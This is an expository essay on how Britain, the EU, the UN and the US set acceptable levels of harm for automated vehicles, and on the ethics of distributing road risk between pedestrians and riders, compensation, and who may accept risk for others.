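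Suppose one manufacturer compares the hypothetical fleet with the crash record of sober, attentive drivers. It finds three deaths for the fleet against two for the drivers, so its safety case fails. Another manufacturer with an identical fleet lists what a good driver does, such as keeping a safe distance and yielding at crosswalks, and shows that its cars do those things. Its case might succeed without any comparison of deaths. Whether the authority reaches the same decision on both fleets depends on how hard it questions the second manufacturer.

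Regulators are still working out how to do that questioning. In a September 2026 paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has pointed out that when one AI model does the entire driving task, people have limited insight into its decisions, which makes the cause of an accident hard to find. A manufacturer would have similar trouble explaining in a safety case why the model will behave well in conditions it has not encountered.

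### Great Britain

Britain has debated the choice of human driver more openly than most countries. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation, recounts that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission put forward three possible standards in their review of the law:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
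- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who replied to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended in 2022 that the law require a minister to publish a standard.

The invented fleet would meet the standard based on average drivers but not the one based on careful drivers. The standard based on fault could favor the more dangerous setting. Suppose an assessor blames the car for every death that follows a false alarm, and blames pedestrians for the deaths that occur when they step out without looking. The car would then be at fault for two deaths if it brakes readily and only one if it brakes less readily, although total deaths would rise from three to four.

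Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the minister must write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

A fleet can meet one aim without meeting the other. The invented fleet improves road safety if it replaces average drivers, but it drives less safely than careful ones. A fleet that drove exactly as well as careful people could still make the roads more dangerous if cheap rides drew passengers away from trains and added enough traffic. The Department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall as well. That seems likely where they replace ordinary driving, but not necessarily where they replace train journeys.

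#### The draft principles of June 2026

The Act allows for a standard above that of careful and competent drivers. In its draft Statement of Safety Principles, published on June 17, 2026, the Department proposes to set the minimum standard equal to theirs. The Department says zero collisions would be "unrealistic" because automated vehicles will sometimes behave differently from humans and may bring new risks, especially in mixed traffic.

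Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines, which do not get tired or drunk. The Department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would go beyond the UN rules and delay vehicles that could save lives.

The argument about delay depends on how long a stricter standard would hold vehicles back and how many more deaths it would then prevent. If the invented fleet starts now, with three deaths a year instead of five, it saves two lives in the first year. Suppose a stricter standard delays the fleet by a year but then reduces its deaths to two a year. The stricter standard results in two more deaths in the first year and one fewer each year afterward, so the totals are equal at the end of the third year. With a longer delay or a smaller reduction in deaths, the stricter standard would take longer to catch up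 with the Department's choice. The Department estimates neither the delay nor the reduction, so its conclusion is plausible but unproven.

The draft translates the standard into ten principles. Most describe behavior: obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, being predictable, and interacting safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services. The vehicle must also stay within its design limits and suit the place where it operates. Participants in public workshops also described good driving in terms of behavior. The Dutch vehicle authority has taken a similar approach to automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

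Examiners can observe how a vehicle behaves before it goes on sale, but no one can count the deaths it causes until afterward. However, a list of behaviors doesn't specify a rate of harm. A car could brake smoothly, signal correctly and respond to every hazard in its tests, and still kill people in situations the tests left out.

Respondents had suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few percent of drivers. The Department declined to adopt one and gave several reasons:

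- Early deployments will be too small to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets the number.
- Collision rates differ between types of road, and local police records are not always reliable, so a fair benchmark is hard to set.
- Collisions become known only after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the decision to authorize them.

These are strong reasons not to make a number a condition of entry, but weaker reasons not to publish one as an aim to check later. The government already has such an aim for the roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. The EU has also published an indicative figure without requiring every manufacturer to meet it.

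The draft is more specific about the comparison drivers. Data on human driving must sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, and come from comparable places and circumstances. This limits what foreign evidence can prove. The Department cites American research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It treats this as evidence that current vehicles are safer than an average driver, but cautions that the findings concern one operator and may not apply in Britain.

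#### Protection for each group of road users

The sixth draft principle says that automated vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Unlike a comparison of total deaths, this principle can distinguish between the invented fleet's two settings. Braking more readily leaves neither group worse off than under human driving, since pedestrian deaths stay at one and deaths in cars fall from four to two. Braking less readily raises pedestrian deaths from one to three, which looks disproportionate by any ordinary reading.

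However, the draft does not define "disproportionate", and elsewhere in the consultation the Department says more strictly that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Under that stricter wording, a rise in expected pedestrian deaths from 1 to 1.1 would be unacceptable even if total deaths fell by half, but the principle as drafted might allow it. The minister must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorize a vehicle, so the difference could affect which fleets are allowed on the road.

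#### After the consultation closed

The consultation ended on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In response, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) argued that automated vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

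The government appears not to have published its reply to the consultation by early December 2026. When the consultation opened, the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final principles would come before it for approval in 2027. The two aims in the Act are already law, but the standard and the ten principles remain proposals until then.

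### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority decides before sale whether an automated vehicle is as safe as a human driver. A bill in Congress, the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026), or SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Representative Bob Latta introduced it on February 5, 2026, and the House referred it to committee.

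NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, has so far treated safety cases as a subject for voluntary guidance. On July 31, 2026, it invited comments on topics for new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and NHTSA may extend it. The bill would make safety cases compulsory while NHTSA is still deciding how to recommend them. Even then, the rules would not specify how much harm is acceptable unless Congress or NHTSA also set a threshold.

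NHTSA's other work has not set an accepted level of harm either. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA (2026) also asked for public comment on the draft Global Technical Regulation to inform the American position and any later domestic action. Neither step requires manufacturers to match a careful and competent driver.

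Federal law allows NHTSA to act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, so the level of harm it tolerates can be inferred mainly from the defects it pursues after vehicles are on the road. The Cruise recall shows that the agency would not accept that company's pattern of hard braking, but not at what rate of hard braking it would have closed the case without a recall.

### Stated and implicit levels

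The table applies each approach to the invented fleet. It assumes that average human drivers would kill five people a year over the fleet's mileage and that careful and competent drivers would kill two.

| Authority | Comparison | Published number | Most deaths a year for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Human driving | None | 4 |
| EU | Manual driving in a comparable service | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | 5 by the definition, 2 by the number |
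| UN | Competent and careful driver | None | 2, if the manufacturer compares deaths |
| Great Britain | Careful and competent driver, with protection for each group | None | 2 |
| United States, federal | None before sale | None | No set limit |

Only the EU states a level of harm that an outsider could check against a fleet's record, and it lets manufacturers argue for a different measure. Germany's commission, the UN and Britain each accept a level that depends on how many people human drivers would kill. The table shows limits of two deaths only because the example assumes that careful drivers would kill two people.

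Britain will find it hard to avoid putting a number on the harm it accepts. The Act requires the minister to report every year on how the vehicles perform, and the Department says it will use this monitoring to assess whether they are meeting both aims. To do so, officials will have to estimate how many people careful and competent drivers would have killed or injured on the same roads.

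## Is it fair to expose some people to harm so that fewer are harmed overall?

Regulators who compare automated vehicles with human drivers mostly compare total harm. But the people who die under a new system are usually not those who would have died under the old one, and more of them may come from one group. Germany's commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, and under Britain's draft principles, no group of road users should face a disproportionate rise in risk. Under both rules, a lower total does not always justify the harm, a view that some supporters of early deployment reject.

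### The cost of delay

The argument for exposing some people to harm so that fewer are harmed overall is aggregative, which means that it adds up the harms to everyone under each option and supports the option with the smallest total. If automated cars would kill fewer people each year than human drivers do, the difference is the number of additional deaths caused by each year of delay in introducing them.

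The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes two of the report's 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and take 30 years to reach 80% of miles. Those cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. An early start saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the near term in most of them.

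A simplified version of the calculation shows where the benefit comes from. The lives saved in a year are roughly

D × s × r,

where D is the number of deaths there would be without automated cars, s is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and r is the fraction by which they reduce the risk. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With that figure for D, cars that drive 1% of miles and are 10% safer save 37 lives a year. Cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes late, so the case for an early start depends on whether it brings those later years forward.

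RAND assumes that deploying autonomous cars early makes them safer sooner, because their software improves with experience and a large fleet gains experience faster. If developers could improve the software just as quickly with small test fleets and simulation, waiting would do less harm, though it would still postpone the slow replacement of older cars. The model can't settle this because, according to Kalra and Groves (2017) in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, it does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those figures, along with the growth in traffic, the effect of automation on demand for travel and the safety of other vehicles. The 500 scenarios therefore show that the conclusion holds under many different assumptions, but not how likely any of those assumptions is.

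The 2020 scenario failed as a forecast, since no company sold consumers such a car that year. Robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen reviewed the evidence in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). Kalra also thought the right moment probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.

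Counting lives also requires the right comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of ordinary traffic, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. Turning the computer driver on makes each car more dangerous, but a comparison with older cars doesn't show this because the better brakes offset the added danger. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, although their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle. A body that cares only about total deaths should therefore ask how many people the same cars would kill with humans driving them.

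Minimizing total deaths does not require the first automated cars to be safer than human drivers. Putting cars on the road now that are more dangerous than human drivers could save lives overall if it led to much safer cars sooner. Koopman and Widen object that today's road users would then bear extra risk for the benefit of future ones. RAND's early-start policy avoids this problem because it limits the first cars to those 10% safer than human drivers, but minimizing deaths would not by itself require that limit.

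### Fewer deaths, but more of them pedestrians

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year: 20 pedestrians and 80 people in cars. Automated cars would kill 60: 30 pedestrians and 30 people in cars. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

The net saving of 40 understates how many people's fates change. If the two kinds of driving kill people in unrelated circumstances, almost none of the 60 would have been among the 100. Switching to automated cars then saves about 100 people and kills about 60 others. A bystander who would have lived dies, while someone a drunk driver would have killed survives. Philosophers working on automated harming, meaning harm that results from a machine's own decision, have recently asked whether this exchange of victims matters in itself. A defender of the switch can answer that the body also licenses human drivers, so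 the 100 deaths result from its permission as much as the 60 would.

The rise in pedestrian deaths is a harder objection to answer. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's observation that people might not accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme case. In it, American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding automated car that has just run a red light.

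Few people would call that outcome acceptable, but the example raises several objections at once. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and every death happens in the same way. A failure that uniform would probably be cheap to fix, so even someone who only counts lives would want it fixed. The invented city is a better test of fairness because it leaves out the lawbreaking and the obvious remedy. The case against the switch is weaker there, but pedestrians can still ask why they should face more danger so that people in cars face less.

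Koopman would treat pedestrians' safety as a constraint. A fleet would have to meet several minimum conditions, including causing no more total harm than human driving and not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group. Doing very well on one condition couldn't make up for failing another. Automated cars in the invented city would stay off the road until their makers reduced pedestrian deaths, and each year of waiting would result in 40 more deaths overall. Koopman accepts that the approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first.

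Much of Koopman's argument is about how the public will react, which does not settle whether an arrangement is fair. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that designers should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce injuries and deaths. Human drivers mostly settle on the spot who bears the risk. Self-driving vehicles let people choose in advance the principles for distributing it, as Kauppinen points out in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*

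A rule that protects every group also needs a list of groups, because almost any change in traffic raises the risk for some group if the groups are small enough, such as cyclists who ride before dawn on one particular street. Koopman and Widen suggest listing groups that are especially vulnerable or historically disadvantaged, including children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. Their *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin. The district also has unusually many emergency calls, so these figures do not show that robotaxis behaved worse there than elsewhere, but its residents may still have borne more of the risk.

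### Prospects beforehand or the victim's complaint afterward

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, does not add up harms across people. On this view, an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own account, and the strongest individual objection usually prevails. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. None of the ten million has an objection nearly as strong as the man's, so killing him is wrong however many people would benefit.

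Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the strength of each person's objection by their prospects before anyone is hurt, so an objection to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as strong as an objection to certain death. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by the expected outcome, so the eventual victim has a full-strength objection even though nobody yet knows who that will be.

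*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses Johann Frick's vaccination example, in which the ex ante and ex post views disagree. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the expected value for each child is 8 with the first vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the second. On the ex ante view, the second vaccine is better because it improves every child's prospects. On the ex post view, the first is better because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg. Scanlon reasoned ex post but later changed his position and credited Frick.

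In the invented city, the ex ante verdict depends on who walks and who rides. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60 in every row below.

| Who walks and who rides | Change in each walker's yearly risk, per million | Change in each rider's yearly risk, per million | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does both equally | −40 | −40 | Permit |
| 200,000 only walk, 800,000 only ride | +50 | −62.5 | Permit |
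| 100,000 only walk, 900,000 only ride | +100 | −55.6 | Refuse |

If everyone both rides and walks, everyone becomes safer. In the middle row, walkers lose, but each rider would lose slightly more if the body refused. In the last row, the extra pedestrian deaths fall on half as many people, so each walker has a stronger objection than any rider.

The verdict can also depend on what the body knows. Suppose the last row describes the city, but nobody has surveyed who walks. As far as the body can tell, each resident's risk falls from 100 to 60 in a million, so the cars are permissible on the ex ante view. Once a survey identifies the walkers, the cars are no longer permissible on that view, although nothing on the road has changed. A body that wanted to approve the cars would therefore have a reason not to find out who walks.

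Rüger raises a similar objection. In his example, a villain holds 26 people in glass boxes and offers a choice between killing the one in ordinary glass and permanently disfiguring the 25 in stronger glass, which would leave each of them at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If the boxes are transparent, both forms of contractualism favor saving the one person's life. If they are opaque, nobody knows who is in the ordinary glass. Each hostage's expected health is then (25/26) × 10 = 9.62 if one person is killed and 9.52 if 25 are disfigured, so the ex ante view favors the killing. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

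A defender of the ex ante view can reply that each hostage, asked beforehand, would choose the single shot for their own sake. Rüger admits to finding this kind of argument "very seductive". It applies well to a city where risks are shared, but much less well where the body could easily find out who bears them. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. Under that proposal, if the walkers' objective risk is higher because they walk more, skipping the survey would not weaken their complaints.

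The ex post view permits the automated cars in every row, despite its reputation for strictness. Someone dies whichever way the body decides, so the strongest complaint on each side is about a death. Endörfer argues that when complaints are equally serious, the larger number can break the tie. An ambulance may therefore speed if speeding kills one person and driving slowly would kill two. By the same reasoning, 60 deaths are better than 100. Not all contractualists accept this tie-breaker, and without it the view gives no answer here.

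The two views disagree most when the benefit is only convenience. If automated cars saved every rider half an hour a day but caused one more death a year, they would probably be permissible on the ex ante view, since saving so much time outweighs a tiny risk for each rider. They would be impermissible on the ex post view, because no rider's lost time compares with a death. Endörfer accepts this result and suggests that perhaps we should not adopt speed regulations that are almost certain to kill someone, though few countries could follow that rule without changing their present traffic.

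Some philosophers try to combine the two approaches. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live under, so a pedestrian who is never hit can still have a complaint. Tomi Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views and allows some harms to be added together across people. Many fairly serious harms can then outweigh one very serious harm, but no number of trivial ones can. This would let a rule-making body weigh deaths against severe injuries without letting shorter commutes outweigh a life.

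### Fair exchange, reciprocity and consent

The walkers might accept the extra danger if they received something in return. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from the principle that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that can be overridden. An absolute right would stop nearly all traffic. Hansson therefore allows others to expose a person to risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

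When everyone in the invented city walks and rides equally, the automated cars easily meet this condition. At first sight, they fail it when 100,000 people only walk. The body could try to make the exchange fair by lowering speed limits, building safer crossings or offering walkers cheap rides. It could also argue that walkers already benefit from the traffic that brings their food and takes them to a hospital. The strength of that argument depends on how widely one draws the system's boundaries, and a wide enough system could make almost any risk look fair.

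In "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher used reciprocity to decide who should receive compensation, arguing that people may recover for injuries from risks greater in degree than, and different in kind from, those they impose on others. Two pilots who share the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation for a collision unless one was at fault. A pilot endangers a farmer below far more than the farmer endangers the pilot, so the pilot should pay if debris hits the farm.

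A pedestrian is in much the same position as the farmer, because people on foot pose little danger to people in cars, whether or not the cars are automated. Fletcher's principle supports compensating pedestrians for harm, even if automated cars make them safer. It applies less clearly to a person in a following car who dies after a false alarm, since that car also puts others at risk. The principle does not settle whether to permit automated cars.

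Exposing people to the risk would be fair if everyone consented. Riders can choose an automated car and read its terms, but a pedestrian "agrees" to the traffic only by leaving home, which is hardly a free choice. However, human driving never had unanimous consent either, and requiring it for automated cars would give each resident a veto. In the invented city, a single veto would keep in place the system that kills 100 people a year.

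Riders' consent also has limits. According to recent work on automated harming, people may ordinarily protect their own lives even when sacrificing themselves would save several strangers. But a government has to treat everyone's life as equally valuable, so it may have to forbid a car from favoring its passengers in ways that the passengers could permissibly favor themselves.

### Careless driving behind a good average

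Even a fleet that makes every group safer will sometimes drive badly. Koopman and Widen describe a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while its owner sleeps inside. A human driver who did this would probably be negligent and might be charged with homicide. Forty years of safe driving would not excuse them. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide", and conclude that a computer driver that halves the death rate should not be excused for negligent driving either.

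Koopman and Widen describe a real crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. The robotaxi stopped, then lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. A low average rate of harm could not show that it was reasonable to move the vehicle before finding out where she was.

One reply is that a regulator can permit a fleet because of its overall record and still hold the manufacturer responsible when a car runs a red light. This reply accepts much of Koopman and Widen's objection, since they also favor holding manufacturers responsible. But they also require, among other conditions, that a fleet not drive negligently if it is to be called acceptably safe.

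That condition raises a problem of scale. The fleet in the earlier sections drives 500 million miles a year, as much as 40,000 people who each drive 12,500 miles. Some of those people would run a red light, and nobody would revoke all 40,000 licenses because of it. If the body treats the fleet as one driver, a handful of serious errors a year could disqualify it, even if its error rate is far below that of careful people. Koopman acknowledges that it is hard to decide how to count violations when one computer driver operates many vehicles. Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small amounts" of negligent driving, which is more realistic than requiring none but doesn't specify a limit.

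The objection is more convincing against failures that a maker chooses or could easily remove. US regulators secured a recall of a driving system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Even if cars with that system had killed fewer people than human drivers, the illegal maneuver would not have been necessary for that result. Failing to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain may be different if no available sensor would have detected her. A low average rate of harm can justify accepting only the errors that cannot be separated from the system that achieves it.

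Koopman and Widen also warn against judging a fleet only by the crashes it is blamed for. They imagine that other drivers rear-end robotaxis twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, and are blamed every time. They would therefore compare a fleet with human drivers on total crashes as well as at-fault crashes.

### When a permitted act creates a debt

Even if a body decides that the automated cars are permissible, someone may still owe the victims something. Two well-known cases show why.

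The philosopher Joel Feinberg's "Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life" (1978) describes a hiker caught in a life-threatening blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the absent owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that she may do this and that she should pay the owner afterward. She had a good enough reason to override the owner's rights, but the owner still had those rights, so she owes compensation.

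The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* in 1910. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. Waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court would not have required payment if the storm had driven an uncontrolled ship into the dock. A dissenting judge thought that dock owners who do business with ships accept the risk of storms.

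One question in some recent work on automated harming is whether a death caused by a self-driving car is simply bad luck, like a lightning strike, since the car has no moral duties to breach. *Vincent* suggests that the comparison fails because people decided to put the car on the road knowing that such cars would kill someone, much as the crew knew that the waves were damaging the dock. The decision may have been right, but the harm still came from a choice made for the benefit of others. Philosophers often say that a justified act of this kind "infringes" the victim's right, and reserve "violates" for unjustified acts.

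The analogy with the fleet is imperfect. The hiker and the shipowner damaged property to save something of their own, whereas the fleet puts strangers' lives at risk and benefits riders, the company and everyone who would otherwise have died. It is therefore less obvious who owes compensation. It is also less clear that compensation can make up for a death the way $500 made up for the damage to the dock.

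### Whether payment makes the risk permissible

Payment could be a condition of imposing a risk on people, or only a way to make up for harm afterward. Endörfer explores the difference through the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured this way. One policy pays $500,000 to anyone who is hurt, an amount assumed to make up for the harm in full. Another pays everyone 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more.

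Before anyone is hurt, both payments are worth an average of 50 cents per person ($500,000 ÷ 1,000,000). A contractualist who judges only by prospects therefore has no reason to prefer the first policy, and has a reason to prefer the second if the advance payment rises to a dollar. Yet it would be callous to remind Jeb of his dollar while he lies injured in the field, a point Endörfer calls the callousness objection.

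The same reasoning would allow a strange arrangement in the invented city, in which the operator pays every walker $710 a year and refuses to give a dead pedestrian's family anything more. In that city, 200,000 people travel only on foot, and the automated cars add 50 in a million to each walker's yearly risk of death. The payment equals the value of that added risk when a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the figure the US government uses.

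Defenders of the ex ante view have several answers, and Endörfer disputes each. One is that people who dislike risk would want insurance instead of a small payment, but a somewhat larger payment could overcome that preference. Another is that society has a general duty to help the injured. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still bears most of his loss. If it is as generous as full compensation, it also makes the rival ex post view much less restrictive, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. Endörfer's argument is persuasive against anyone who judges by prospects alone, but weaker against a body that uses prospects to decide what to permit and a separate principle, such as Fletcher's, to decide who gets paid.

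On the ex post view, payment can help make a risk permissible. If payment fully makes up for an injury, the strongest remaining complaint may belong to people who would lose the activity's benefits if it were prohibited. But payment does not excuse every risk. Endörfer considers a man who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's leg, pulls the trigger and pays for any wound. His conduct is wrong even if he pays in full, because of how it treats the stranger.

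Money also can't fully compensate someone who dies. If an automated car kills a pedestrian, a payment can replace her income and support her children, but this covers only her survivors' part of the loss. A guarantee of payment can therefore help to justify the risk of a broken leg, but the risk of death needs another justification, such as the other deaths that the cars prevent.

Rule-makers could have to choose between reducing harm and compensating for it. Suppose one system kills 60 people a year and leaves their families with nobody to sue, while another kills 100 but gives every family a defendant who can pay. It would be perverse to choose the second for the sake of compensation, since compensation matters only because the people it is meant to protect matter. Rule-makers seldom face this choice, though, because they can permit the safer system on condition that someone compensates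 the families.

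## Who may accept a risk on other people's behalf?

If pedestrians cannot each have a veto over automated cars, somebody has to accept the risk for them. Whether that decision is legitimate depends on who makes it and how, as well as on how many people the cars will kill.

### Accepted and acceptable

A community may tolerate a technology that it has good reason to refuse. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, calls a technology socially accepted if a community accepts or merely tolerates it. Whether the technology is ethically acceptable is a separate question that requires thinking through the moral issues it raises.

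One of Taebi's examples is a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them what kind it was or giving them figures for the risk. It also consulted communities farther away instead of those closest to the proposed sites. The nominations were a form of acceptance, but they were weak evidence that the plant was acceptable. Payment can distort acceptance too. A poor country might agree to store a rich country's nuclear waste only because it needs the money.

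The same thing could happen with automated cars. In the version of the invented city where 900,000 people only ride and 100,000 only walk, the cars make walking more dangerous, but a vote to allow them would pass by nine to one if everyone voted for their own safety. Better consultation does not fully solve the problem. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects that turn wastewater into drinking water and concludes that even an ideal strategy for public participation cannot ensure that a project is ethically acceptable.

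Taebi still thinks the opinions of affected people should count. They have a right to know about a risk and a claim to be asked, even if nobody can have a veto. They also hold different moral values, and they know things about their own surroundings that experts don't. To combine opinion with ethical analysis, Taebi proposes wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People using it compare moral theories, general principles and judgments about particular cases, and keep revising each until all three fit together.

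### Four kinds of decision-maker

Legislatures, regulators, standards committees and companies all accept risks for other people, but on different authority.

| Decision-maker | Authority | Knowledge | Answers to | Ways to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Makes the law | Broad, but relies on witnesses and officials for technical matters | Voters | Elections, new laws and, in some countries, constitutional courts |
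| Minister or regulator | Powers granted by the legislature | Its own experts, and data it can demand from companies | The legislature or the head of government | Court review, mainly of whether it acted lawfully and rationally |
| Standards committee | None of its own, until a law or contract adopts its work | Detailed engineering knowledge, much of it from industry | Its members and parent organization | Comments and appeals within the organization |
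| Company | Control of its own product, within the law | The most about its own system | Owners and customers | Lawsuits, regulators and lost sales |

A legislature has the best claim to decide who should bear a risk, because many of the people affected can vote it out, but it is badly placed to judge whether a camera will detect a cyclist at dusk. Britain therefore divides the work. Parliament set the aims and must approve the safety principles, while a minister writes them and authorizes the vehicles. Parliament did not define a "careful and competent" driver, so the minister largely decides how strict that standard is.

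Standards committees can influence such decisions without anyone intending it. Brooks (2026), director of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, gave an example to a House subcommittee on January 13. A discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have made federal regulators adopt the levels of automation that SAE, a standards body, wrote for engineers, and would have used them to limit the law to Level 3 and above. This would have excluded Level 2 cars, which steer and control their speed but need a human to supervise. Brooks testified that Level 2 cars had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. There are also far more of them, so this does not show that they are more dangerous per mile.

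International rules can also change who decides what risk is acceptable. techUK, a British technology trade association, argues that a vehicle that meets the UN's technical requirements should be treated as meeting Britain's pre-deployment safety requirements. That would spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it would also move much of the decision from a minister who answers to Parliament to an international forum that voters cannot remove.

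Companies know the most about their systems but have the weakest claim to accept risks for strangers. Pedestrians are not customers, so they cannot switch to another company. Even riders may have little power, because a company's terms can require them to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of in court. Brooks wants Congress to forbid such terms.

A risk can also be accepted without anyone deciding to accept it. According to Brooks, another proposal, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would let manufacturers apply to deploy up to 90,000 vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards, instead of 2,500. If regulators failed to decide within a year, the application would succeed automatically, and people on the road would face a risk that no official had judged acceptable.

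### Should manufacturers certify their own safety cases?

The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have required manufacturers to write safety cases but not to submit them to the government. According to Brooks, manufacturers would have assessed their own safety cases, federal officials could have seen them only during a crash investigation or after a formal demand from the Secretary of Transportation, and the public could not have seen them at all.

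One argument for letting manufacturers accept risk on other people's behalf is that they understand their systems better than any official does. Another is that a regulator without enough specialists could delay a car that would save lives. American manufacturers already certify their own conventional cars, but federal standards specify the required performance and the test, so regulators can buy a car, repeat the test and catch a false claim. A manufacturer that writes a safety case also chooses what to claim and what evidence is sufficient, so outsiders cannot check its claims unless they can read the safety case.

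British companies have also defended safety cases. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence on the safety principles. Several from industry argued that it was better to judge a vehicle by the safety case required under the UN rules than by comparing it with human drivers. But those rules require an authority to assess the safety case, so this argument does not support letting manufacturers withhold it. Critics still thought the British approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' evidence, and compared it unfavorably with driver licensing and medicines regulation.

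Brooks also objected that the draft would have overridden many state and local laws without creating any federal safety standard for automated driving, and feared that it would weaken injured people's negligence claims. If Brooks was right, a manufacturer's private judgment would have replaced several public checks. These criticisms apply to the January draft and may not apply to the bill introduced in February or to later versions.

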